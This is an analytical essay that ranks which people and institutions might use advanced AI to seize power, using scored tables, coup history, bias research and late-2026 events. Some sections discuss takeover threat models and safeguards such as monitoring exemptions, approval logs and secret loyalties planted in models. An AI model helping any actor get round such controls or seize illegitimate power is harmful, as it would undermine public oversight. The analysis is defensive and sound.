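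*Who shapes global risk?* (FJehn, 2026) contrasts two ways of choosing whom to watch for global catastrophes of any kind. One starts with motive, by looking for people who would press a button that killed everybody, and leads to doomsday cults and a few violent extremists. The other starts with resources and leads to governments, armies and large companies, even though hardly any of them want a catastrophe. FJehn favours the second approach and suggests that the US military could be considered the largest contributor to global risk, because of its carbon emissions, its nuclear weapons and its work on autonomous weapons. Amodei, who wants to arm democracies with AI, could accept much of this, since an army can make an accidental catastrophe more likely without wanting to rule anyone.

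The best argument for starting with resources comes from a model by Sandberg and Nelson, which FJehn describes. In the model, an attacker has to complete a series of steps, each of which is harder for a group with few resources. To use invented numbers, suppose there are eight steps, and a powerful organisation has a 90% chance of completing each while a small group has 50%. The organisation succeeds about 43% of the time and the group about 0.4%, so it would take roughly 110 such groups to pose the same danger. If AI raised the small group's chance at each step to 80%, it would succeed about 17% of the time, and three such groups would be more dangerous than the organisation. The case for focusing on powerful institutions therefore weakens as strong AI spreads.

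*Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse* (Martin, 2024), published by the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, rates scenarios from 1 to 10 for plausibility and, separately, for severity. Severity is the chance that a scenario, if it happened, would permanently destroy humanity's potential. The scores are first impressions, based on a world about ten to twenty years ahead. Six of the scenarios involve a concentration of power.

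| Scenario | Plausibility | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| China conquers the world | 2 | 6 |
| A coalition backed by China's ruling party spreads totalitarianism | 3 | 5 |
| A democratic alliance becomes a permanent surveillance state | 3 | 4 |
| An AI company seizes world power | 3 | 4 |
| An AI company becomes an unchallengeable monopoly | 6 | 3 |
| Owners of automated businesses leave most people powerless | 6 | 4 |

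Chinese conquest comes first for severity and last for plausibility. Martin doubts it will happen, because China would need a technological lead large enough to be confident of winning a nuclear war, and a ruler who wanted to conquer the world. Few rulers of powerful countries seem to have wanted that.

Martin and Amodei both doubt that an AI company will seize power, but for different reasons. Martin thinks the main barrier is that a company would have to be willing to do it, while Amodei stresses that a company lacks a state's legitimacy and infrastructure. If Martin is right, a new chief executive or a frightening rival could quickly remove the barrier. The danger would grow more slowly if Amodei is right, as the company acquired robots, government contracts and political allies, and outsiders would have more to observe. Members of the AI Futures team put the chance of a chief executive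 becoming dictator at 2% to 20%, so they evidently think neither barrier is secure.

### How much of the disagreement is about outcomes

| Source | Outcome | What it weights most | What it mostly leaves out | Main reason it differs from Amodei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei | Repression at home and domination abroad | AI combined with state power | Personal motives | – |
| Davidson and colleagues | A coup in one state | Control of AI or armed force | Comparison of motives | Outcome |
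| *AI Behind Closed Doors* | A coup using a company's internal AI | Access | Motive | Outcome |
| *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* | Takeover using superintelligence | Control of the AI | Motive and other assets | Belief about what AI can do alone |
| The 2023 scheme | Existential catastrophe | No single factor | Opportunity | It ranks nobody |
| *AI Integrity* | Tampering with AI systems | Capability and incentive | The US government as a suspect | Outcome |
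| FJehn | Global catastrophe of any kind | Resources | Wish to rule | Outcome |
| Martin | Existential catastrophe through misuse | Plausibility and severity of scenarios | Separate scores for actors | Both outcome and belief |

Different outcomes explain more of the disagreement than different beliefs about the actors do. Applying Martin's scores to Amodei's tiers shows how this works. Multiply plausibility by severity and take the highest-scoring scenario for each tier. AI companies get 18, the Chinese party 15 and democracies 12, so companies move from last place to first. (Amodei's third tier has no scenario of its own, and the owners in the final scenario need not run AI companies.)

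The companies' score of 18 comes from the monopoly scenario, in which a company dominates markets and politicians without overthrowing a government. If only an outright seizure of power counts, companies fall to 12, level with democracies, and the party ranks first. The scores are too rough to support fine distinctions between totals of 12, 15 and 18. But they show that two people with the same beliefs might put AI companies at opposite ends of a list because only one of them counts gradual domination.

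Replacing the earlier test of motive for dominating several states with Amodei's test reveals a real difference in belief. The means and opportunity scores stay the same, but the Chinese party's motive score rises from 0.5 to 0.8 because of its history of repression. The motive scores of the US president and the company leader fall to 0.2 because they lack a comparable history.

| Actor | Original motive | Original product | Motive judged by repression | New product |
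|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's ruling party | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.8 | 0.200 |
| US president | 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.2 | 0.080 |
| AI company leader | 0.5 | 0.050 | 0.2 | 0.020 |

The new order matches Amodei's. If the president kept his 0.5, he would tie with the party at 0.200. The dispute over first place is therefore about whether repression at home is good evidence of a readiness to dominate other countries.

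Amodei makes a reasonable case that a government's repression at home is evidence that it might seek conquest abroad. A government that already ignores its own citizens' consent has less reason to respect that of foreigners, and China exports surveillance technology to other autocracies. But many repressive governments have lasted for decades without trying to conquer anyone, and Britain and France ruled large empires while holding elections at home. Past repression is much better evidence about entrenching a regime than about foreign conquest, so an analyst should give it full weight when assessing entrenchment but use it cautiously when assessing conquest.

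### What a large expert survey can add

Asking many experts should reduce the influence of any one author's position. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds in late 2025. Between rounds, the experts saw one another's anonymous answers and could change their own. On average, those who rated power centralisation gave it an 18% chance of causing catastrophic harm by 2030 if current practices continued, and 11% if governments and companies took cost-effective precautions. When all the experts chose their three greatest concerns, power centralisation came second, after weapons and cyberattacks.

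The 18% covers more than coups, because the survey's definition of power centralisation included an unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and a financial loss of more than $100 billion was enough to count as catastrophic. The experts also rated AI developers and governing bodies as most responsible for addressing most risks. Responsibility here included the duty and the ability to prevent harm as well as a part in causing it, so a regulator could score high because it ought to act, even if nobody feared that it would seize power.

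About 79% of the panel came from Europe or North America. Saeri and colleagues quote one participant who considered the global South "incredibly vulnerable" to the concentration of AI resources in the North. For a country with no leading AI company, the gap between Amodei's first two tiers may matter less than its dependence on whichever of them supplies its models. An analyst in Beijing might rank the United States and its allies first, given the Chinese government's complaint about exclusive groups that hold back other countries' AI. All these rankings could use the same evidence on means, but their authors would probably disagree about whose motives to trust.

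## Checking for candidates the ranking has missed

The published rankings differ in order, but in most of them the candidates come from the same few groups: governments, ruling parties, armies and AI companies. An analyst can't score an actor who isn't on the list. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) points out that people respond to the hazards they perceive. Nobody is likely, then, to design precautions against a missing candidate either.

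### Why famous names come first

Scores depend on public evidence, and there is far more of it about a chief executive who gives weekly interviews than about the person who runs the company's servers. Anyone planning to take power illegitimately also has good reason to stay out of the news.

Memory adds to the bias. In *Availability*, Tversky and Kahneman (1973) proposed that people judge how common or likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. In one experiment, people heard a recorded list of 39 names, with either 19 famous women and 20 less famous men or 19 famous men and 20 less famous women. They recalled an average of 12.3 of the famous names and 8.4 of the others. When a separate group judged whether the list contained more men or more women, 80 out of 99 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

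Trying harder may not help. In another experiment, most people wrongly thought that letters such as K appear more often as the first letter of a word than as the third, and paying for accuracy made no difference.

These people were judging names and letters rather than threats, and memory is often a good guide. Most famous leaders are famous because they hold powerful posts, so they belong on the list. The bias becomes a problem when the analyst writes them down and then stops.

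It is easier to stop looking for missing candidates when a list looks complete. In *Fault Trees* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein report that people shown diagrams sorting the possible causes of a failure into branches were "quite insensitive to what had been left out". In *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees* (1994), Russo and Kolzow report that when a diagram omits some branches, people move only part of those branches' probability to the one labelled "all other". An analyst who adds a row for "anyone else" will therefore probably rate it too low.

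### Two rulers whom others underrated

On 1 September 1969 a group of young Libyan officers overthrew King Idris. Their leader, Muammar Qaddafi, was 27 and little known, and the coup astonished many people in the US State Department, according to ADST (2016), which collects diplomats' recollections. Vandewalle's *Libya's Revolution in Perspective* says that people in the West and much of the Middle East had generally expected senior officers to take over.

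Intel Today's *Fifty Years Ago* (2019) quotes a memo to Henry Kissinger, written eight days after the Libyan coup, that explains why the United States was surprised. Libya accepted no military attachés, American contact with its officers went through a mission that had no intelligence role, and junior officers seldom met foreigners. The plotters had bypassed "the generation of command from which we expected the challenge". Britain was also surprised, although it had trained the Libyan army.

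Even after the 1969 coup in Libya, some people looked for a well-known person behind it. Time's *Textbook Coup in a Desert Kingdom* reported a rumour that the real leader was a civilian, possibly a former prime minister. Two weeks after the coup, the CIA's *Implications of the Libyan Coup* still described the new rulers as "shadowy figures".

Observers had underrated the army's means as well. It had 8,000 men and no tanks, the royalist police greatly outnumbered it, and the main cities were hundreds of miles apart. The CIA guessed that 50 to 60 officers, mostly captains and lieutenants, had seized power with some armoured cars.

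Stalin's case was different, because his rivals knew him well. In April 1922 a brief notice in Pravda announced that he was the party's general secretary. *Appointment of Stalin as General Secretary*, from Seventeen Moments in Soviet History, describes how control of appointments and information turned this managerial job into a power base. According to Siegelbaum's *Lenin's Succession*, the Secretariat was "not a particularly exalted institution" at the time, and Stalin seemed to lack the brilliance people expected of a party leader. He used the post to put supporters into the central offices and the provinces.

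According to notes from the winter of 1922–23, whose authenticity the historian Stephen Kotkin disputes, Lenin thought Stalin was too rude to be general secretary and wanted him removed. But by the time the Central Committee heard the notes in May 1924, Zinoviev and Kamenev had allied with Stalin against Trotsky, who was famous and headed the council in charge of the army. They helped Stalin keep his post, and by 1926 he had turned on both of them.

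Foreigners knew too little about the Libyan plotters, whereas Stalin's colleagues had the facts but misjudged what he could do with his office. Neither case shows how often obscure people take power, since a great many lieutenants and party secretaries never tried to. Coups by officers at the top of an army succeed much more often than coups by its junior and middle ranks.

### Seven kinds of low-visibility candidate

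| Role | Factor likely to score too low | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Deputies and chiefs of staff | Means, because they can act in the leader's name | Written delegations, including who may instruct AI systems for the leader |
| Heads of security and infrastructure at AI companies | Means, because they grant access and exemptions from monitoring | Permission lists, and a log of who approved each exception |
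| Technical staff who work on training | Means, because job titles understate their access | Records of who changed what and who reviewed it |
| Officials who buy or certify government AI | Means, because they decide which systems an army or ministry trusts | Contract files, waivers and signatures on test certificates |
| Intelligence services | Opportunity, because secrecy laws keep courts and journalists away | Reports by inspectors and legislative committees, including complaints about withheld documents |
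| Foreign agents inside a project | Motive, because their own history may be spotless | Declared foreign contacts and funding, and access that their duties don't explain |
| Owners of computing capacity | Means, because they can cut off one customer or favour another | Leases, ownership registers and electricity contracts |

A chief of staff commands no troops but decides what the leader reads and whom the leader meets. Capozza's *When Coups Win* models coups in which a plotter's strength comes from arms, command and proximity to the ruler, and reports that attempts succeed most often when the plotters have the least firepower. This may be partly because people with few weapons wait for unusually good odds. The finding is compatible with the poor record of junior officers, because someone can hold high rank and be close to the ruler without having any soldiers.

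A ranking can miss dangerous posts that don't exist yet. In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, the plotter is appointed to head a government project that has merged American AI development. He fears that the Pentagon will turn the technology into weapons, and eventually he declares himself head of state. A ranking written before the government created the project would not include him.

*AI Integrity* warns about junior researchers and engineers as well as executives, because junior staff work directly on models and attract less notice. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an early 2025 commentary by a venture capitalist, argues that much of the power in AI companies lay with their technical staff, though their chief executives had become the celebrities. He had heard from a technologist that perhaps 100 people in the world knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, but he thought the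 number had since grown. As AI takes over more of the research, some of the technical staff's power will probably pass to whoever assigns the AI its tasks.

For control of a state, most people in these roles would still get 0.2 for means, because they lack armed force and legal authority. They matter because they could supply what a stronger actor is missing. A foreign agent should count once, either with the state that recruited them or with the company that employs them.

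### Two hundred people at one in a thousand

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a famous leader has a 10% chance of taking power in the next ten years and that 200 obscure people each have a 0.1% chance. If the obscure people's chances are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. The leader ranks far above each of them, but the group is the greater danger. A group of 106 such people would be enough to match the leader.

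The group's total affects which precautions are worth taking. A rule that halved all 200 chances would reduce that total from 18% to 9.5%, a larger drop than halving the leader's chance from 10% to 5%.

The group's total falls sharply if most of its members lack means. If only 20 of the 200 could take power, the total would be 2%. It would also be 2% if each of the 200 had a 0.01% chance instead of 0.1%, and nobody can reliably tell a 0.01% chance from a 0.1% chance.

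The analyst should therefore check the group's total against an estimate for all plotters together. Davidson roughly estimated a 10% chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States, whoever carried it out. Anyone who accepts that estimate for the same ten years can't also give these 200 people a combined chance of 18%. If the group accounted for half of the 10%, each member's chance would be only about 0.026%.

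People's chances of success may also not be independent, because the same conditions affect everyone. Suppose there is a 10% chance that safeguards on AI fail everywhere, that each person then has a 1% chance of taking power, and that nobody has any chance otherwise. Each person's overall chance is still 0.1%, but the chance that at least one succeeds falls to 8.7%, below the leader's 10%. All of that risk comes from the case where safeguards fail, in which the chance that someone succeeds is 87%, so preventing a common failure would be worth more than watching individuals.

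Some of the 200 might also work together. People are poor at estimating how many combinations a group can form. Tversky and Kahneman asked 118 school students how many committees of various sizes ten people could form. The typical estimate fell as the committees got larger, although the true number rises from 45 for pairs to 252 for groups of five. Two hundred people can form 19,900 pairs, far too many to examine. A practical shortcut is to ask which two or three roles would together have everything the outcome requires.

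### A procedure for finding them

The analyst should list roles before names. If the outcome requires command of troops, influence over what a model does and a way to delay the courts, the analyst first asks which posts control each of these, then who holds those posts. The list should cover every institution in the same detail. *Fault Trees* also reports that a branch seemed more important when it was split into two, so a list with five named chief executives and one row for "officials" will make the executives look more dangerous than the evidence warrants.

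The analyst can then imagine that the leader is away for a month and ask who could still approve a training run, open a restricted model to a new user or send orders to a drone unit. The analyst should repeat the exercise with that person away too. In Moscow, the leader did become absent shortly after Stalin's appointment, when Lenin had the first of three strokes in May 1922.

A factor that nobody has observed should still score above zero. On the three-level scale it gets 0.5 with a note, as it does for any unknown actor. In a chain of probabilities it should get a base rate, the best available frequency for people in similar posts, because giving each of 200 unknown officials a 50% chance would be absurd.

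Analysts have to make an effort to use base rates, because reading a description of a person can lead them to neglect those rates. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman describe an experiment in which people read personality sketches and judged whether each person was an engineer or a lawyer. One group was told that 70% of the people were engineers, and the other that 30% were. The first group's odds that a person was an engineer should have been 5.44 times the second group's, but the two groups gave essentially the same answers. Press profiles of a famous executive could lead analysts to make the same mistake.

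Last, a second team should build its own list without seeing the first. The overlap gives a rough idea of how many roles both teams missed. Suppose the first team lists 20 roles and the second lists 15, with 10 on both lists. The first team found two-thirds of the second team's roles, and if it found the same share of all roles, there are 30 in total. Together the lists contain 25, so about five are missing. The true number of missing roles is probably higher, because people who rely on the same sources tend to overlook the same roles. Including someone on the second team who has run a data centre or a ministry's purchasing department would help.

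### Suspecting everyone

An analyst who looks hard enough for hidden plotters may end up suspecting everyone. Suppose a company vets 200 employees, each with a one in a thousand chance of being a plotter, using a test that catches 90% of plotters and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. The test would flag about ten innocent people and, roughly five times in six, no plotters. A more accurate test might require reading employees' private messages or asking about their politics and friends.

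Such vetting could also weaken the check that AI companies' staff provide on their leaders. Brookings calls these employees "society's first line of defense". Employees who feel suspected are less likely to complain, and a leader could use the vetting to get rid of those who do. Some background checks are still necessary, because a foreign recruit may otherwise look like any other good applicant.

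Most other protections can be tied to roles, so they accuse no one. Davidson and colleagues suggest dividing a model's development among separate teams, requiring several people's permission to use a model without guardrails, and comparing logs of AI use with each person's official duties. An engineer who needs a colleague's approval to change training code is no more under suspicion than a pilot with a co-pilot. The same rules should bind the chief executive. Davidson and colleagues add that even powerful leaders have reason to accept such rules now, while nobody knows who will later be in a position to seize power.

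These protections have drawbacks too. Extra approvals slow the work down, and reading everyone's logs is still surveillance. Whoever reads the logs also has a powerful role that few people notice, so that person belongs on the list of candidates and needs someone else to check their work.

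## Revising the order as AI advances

AI may change so much over ten years that an actor who is weak at the start becomes strong by the end. One way to track these changes is to divide the future into four stages according to the work AI does.

| Stage | Scarcest factor | Who gains | Who loses | A sign that it has begun |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistance: AI helps people work | Means | Leaders who already have armies and officials | Anyone hoping to rule without them | Already under way |
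| Research: AI does most AI research | Opportunity | Heads of the leading AI companies | Their technical staff, and slower rivals | An outside evaluator finds that most research at a company goes ahead without human direction |
| Deployment: AI works across government and the armed forces | Motive | Whoever the systems obey | Officials and soldiers who could have refused | A ministry or army unit lets AI carry out orders with nobody placed to refuse them |
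| Physical work: AI does most of it | Means, for everyone who doesn't control the machines | Whoever controls robots, factories and power supplies | Workers, and citizens whose taxes the state no longer needs | Factories turn out more and more robots with hardly anyone on site |

In the assistance stage, few actors have enough means because everyone still needs many helpers. In the research stage, a company head could have far better AI than anyone else but would still have no army, so he would need secrecy and time before the government reacted. By the deployment stage, whoever commands the systems has most of the means and faces few people who can say no. The main protection left is that this person may not want to seize power, and outsiders judge motive less accurately than means or opportunity. Once machines do most physical work, a strike can't stop the factories, and opponents of an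 established ruler have very little to bargain with.

The stages can overlap or arrive out of order. A country at war might automate its army while people still direct AI research. A company head gains the most power relative to a president when the company has reached the research stage and the government still uses AI only as an assistant.

### Where late 2026 falls

In December 2026 governments and armies are in the assistance stage, and at least one company is approaching the research stage. The best evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI caused about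 80% of the current acceleration.

The estimate is uncertain and relies mainly on an index that combines scores from many tests. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, but other ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models gives 1.4. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. Much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026), and political strategy and persuasion are not tasks of that kind.

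Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that doubling a company's progress requires much more than doubling its researchers' output. A model's capability depends on the computing power used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. Growth in computing power did not speed up, so algorithms must have improved roughly two to three times as fast. Improving algorithms takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, labour has to grow by the square of the speed-up, or about four to nine times. Ideas also get harder to find, so Cotra's final estimate is about tenfold, while Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold.

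A tenfold speed-up can lengthen a company's lead, but it doesn't free the company's head from his staff while the research still needs them.

Anthropic's announcement is weaker evidence about the present than it sounds. The company's safety policy has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress, and the company can meet it by either observing such a speed-up or expecting one. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) quotes a filing of 10 November in which Anthropic said it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, Anthropic had said that its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, probably had not met it.

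In October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found no significant speed-up in the company's own progress. AI wrote most of the company's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. By late November, The News International was reporting that Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains.

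The two companies may have had different experiences. Google's best public model tied with Anthropic's in October, and Google credited Argon's score to more computing power and organisational investment. A company can apparently keep up for a while by spending more, even if AI is not yet speeding up its research.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as the point when a company would prefer AI researchers with no people to the world's best human researchers with no AI. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees that full automation of AI research now looks closer, but doubts that progress must then keep accelerating, because a shortage of computing power for experiments might limit progress to several times today's pace.

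### The cryptography findings

In July Anthropic used Claude to find better attacks on two cryptographic algorithms and published them in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). Neither attack affected systems in use. Anthropic disclosed much less about a more serious discovery. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They named no algorithms, withheld their methods and said there was no immediate threat to the public.

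The government's messages were confusing. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) describes two notices from 2 December. In its own notice, the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, but in a joint notice, the NSA and two other bodies said they had found no immediate and widespread threat.

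By 5 December the White House and the companies were coordinating. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the White House circulated the companies' statement alongside one from Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton leads the "Super Intelligence Force" that President Trump announced in October, whose members include the vice president and the treasury secretary (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). He reminded the companies of the accord they had signed at the White House.

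That accord is voluntary. Six companies agreed in September to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves" in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

Digg's *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (December 2026), which summarises a New York Times report, says the NSA went beyond consultation and wanted further work limited to a small team coordinating with it. The joint statement announced no pause. The companies cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's argument that slowing legitimate research will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.

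So far, the government has gained influence over what the companies publish, but there is no sign that it controls what they research or train. It may still have gained some means, because officials who understand the weaknesses before others do might be able to use them to read private messages until everyone has changed their encryption. The NSA's public call to hurry that change is evidence against such a plan, because it shortens the time officials would have to use the weaknesses.

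The episode matters most for the coalition of a president and a company head. Their staffs now have a legitimate reason to share secrets and agree on public statements, and someone could make an improper proposal under cover of that work. An analyst should find out whether congressional committees receive the same briefings as the president's advisers.

### Laws that would let the government block a model

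By 4 December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI, but none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) explains that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. A discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies.

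Amodei made similar proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He wants outside testing, evaluators inside the companies and government power to block risky training. He would also make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). That phrase reflects a worry that large companies can afford to comply with rules that would ruin smaller rivals, leaving fewer companies to check one another.

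Such powers would restrain company heads. An evaluator who can see who changed a training run might catch a secret loyalty before the model reaches the army. A waiting period would give rivals and officials time to examine a new system before it is used to develop its successor.

The same powers could help a president. The Commerce Department is part of the executive branch, so a president who could direct the regulator might block a company that had refused him something and approve one that had not. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic makes this concern more than theoretical. If evaluators reported only to him, he would also learn which company had the most useful unreleased model.

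The disagreement depends largely on whether the president can dismiss a regulator for making an unwelcome decision. Suppose a law lowers a company leader's opportunity to seize the US government from 0.5 to 0.2. The product of the leader's three scores falls from 0.125 to 0.050. If the president controls the regulator, and this raises his means from 0.5 to 0.8, the product of the president's scores rises from 0.200 to 0.320. On these rough scores, the law would add more danger than it removed.

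Congress could keep most of the benefit by requiring evaluators to report to it as well, letting companies appeal to a court, and making each block expire unless a judge extends it. The evaluators should also inspect models the government itself uses, since a law covering only companies would leave the deployment stage unsupervised. Congress could learn a good deal by subpoenaing Anthropic, a proposal Mowshowitz (2026) supports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. This would require no new law and give the president no new power.

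Time is short if the faster forecasts are right. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so even if Congress passed it in January 2027, they would not begin until July 2028.

### Three forecasts and the order each one gives

Some forecasters expect one company to pull ahead. If it doubled its pace while its rivals kept to the old one, its lead would grow by a year's worth of progress at the old pace every year. METR found no clear bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next twelve months, though Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible ones.

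Others expect the state to take control once officials understand what the companies have. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House is considering making the September accord binding. A binding accord would still be far from a takeover, and the administration has so far preferred voluntary arrangements.

Several actors could also remain about equally capable. Google has kept pace with Anthropic, and open models follow within months. Lifland and colleagues think China could probably steal the recipe for training a superhuman AI researcher, and perhaps the model itself. Anthropic and OpenAI found their cryptographic weaknesses separately, which suggests that neither has abilities the other lacks, at least in that field.

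The table applies each forecast to the earlier scores for seizing the US government. If one company pulls ahead and the army and government departments come to depend on its models, its leader's score for means rises to 0.8. If the state takes control of AI development, the president's score for means rises to 0.8 and the company leader's falls to 0.2. If several actors continue to have equally capable AI, Congress, courts and rivals have AI as good as any plotter's, so everyone's score for opportunity falls by one step unless it is already at 0.2.

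| Actor | December 2026 | One company ahead | State in control | Several level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US president | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.320 | 0.125 |
| President and company leader together | 0.128 | 0.128 | 0.128 | 0.080 |
| AI company leader | 0.125 | 0.200 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Senior US officers | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.020 |
| China's ruling party | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

The company leader ties with the president in one column and never scores higher, so on these scores no mixture of the three forecasts puts the company leader first. That would change if the state's dependence on one supplier reduced the president's means to 0.2, because an executive who could switch off the army's systems would have taken over much of the president's power.

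The table omits two kinds of actor. The head of a merged government project would matter if the state took control, and small groups with no insider would matter more if strong AI stayed widely available.

### When to score again

Even forecasters who follow AI closely have to revise their views quickly. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), the team planned to update its forecasts every quarter. In August it barely changed them. Less than three months later, METR reported a speed-up to which even the team's most aggressive model had assigned a probability below 4%.

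A ranking needs a full review every three months and an extra one within about two weeks after any major event. At twice the old pace of progress, three months bring as much change as six months used to. If the pace doubled again, the analyst would need to review the ranking every six weeks to keep up.

| Trigger | What to score again |
|---|---|
| An evaluator finds that most research at a company runs without human direction | The company leader's means, and staff as a check on him |
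| A company uses a much stronger model for six months without releasing it | The length of its lead |
| Congress passes a blocking power, or the White House makes the accord binding | The president's means and company leaders' opportunity |
| The government orders a company to stop research or hand over a model | Means for both, and the coalition's motive |
| An army or ministry removes the people who could refuse an order | Means and opportunity for everyone who can command the system |
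| A president, chief executive or party leader is replaced | Motive for that post |
| A robot factory runs for months with very few workers | Every actor's means |

A plausible report from a qualified outsider should be enough to trigger a review, even if the company has not announced that it has met a threshold. A review does little harm if the report turns out to be wrong. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the company's models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought they had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, almost four months before Anthropic said it had met one.

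Test scores are also becoming less reliable as triggers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most useful for AI research are getting harder to measure. Changes in who can approve, refuse or stop something are often easier to verify than changes in what a model can do.

A ranking should score actors on the AI capabilities available in the period it covers, and the easiest mistake is to score today's actors on future capabilities. For example, an analyst who reads that AI may automate research in 2027 might score a current chief executive 0.8 for means, on the assumption that the executive would control a robot army. Robot armies would come later, when the company may have a different head and the government may have much better defences. Similarly, the current president's term ends in January 2029, perhaps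 before armies have automated very much.

Each stage should therefore have its own table, which updates the opponents' abilities and the likely officeholders as well as the AI. For a ten-year ranking, the analyst can then average the tables, weighting each by how long its stage will probably last. If the presidency's product is 0.200 for half the decade and 0.320 for the other half, its average is 0.260. Using 0.320 throughout would overstate the average by nearly a quarter and assign most of the error to the current president.
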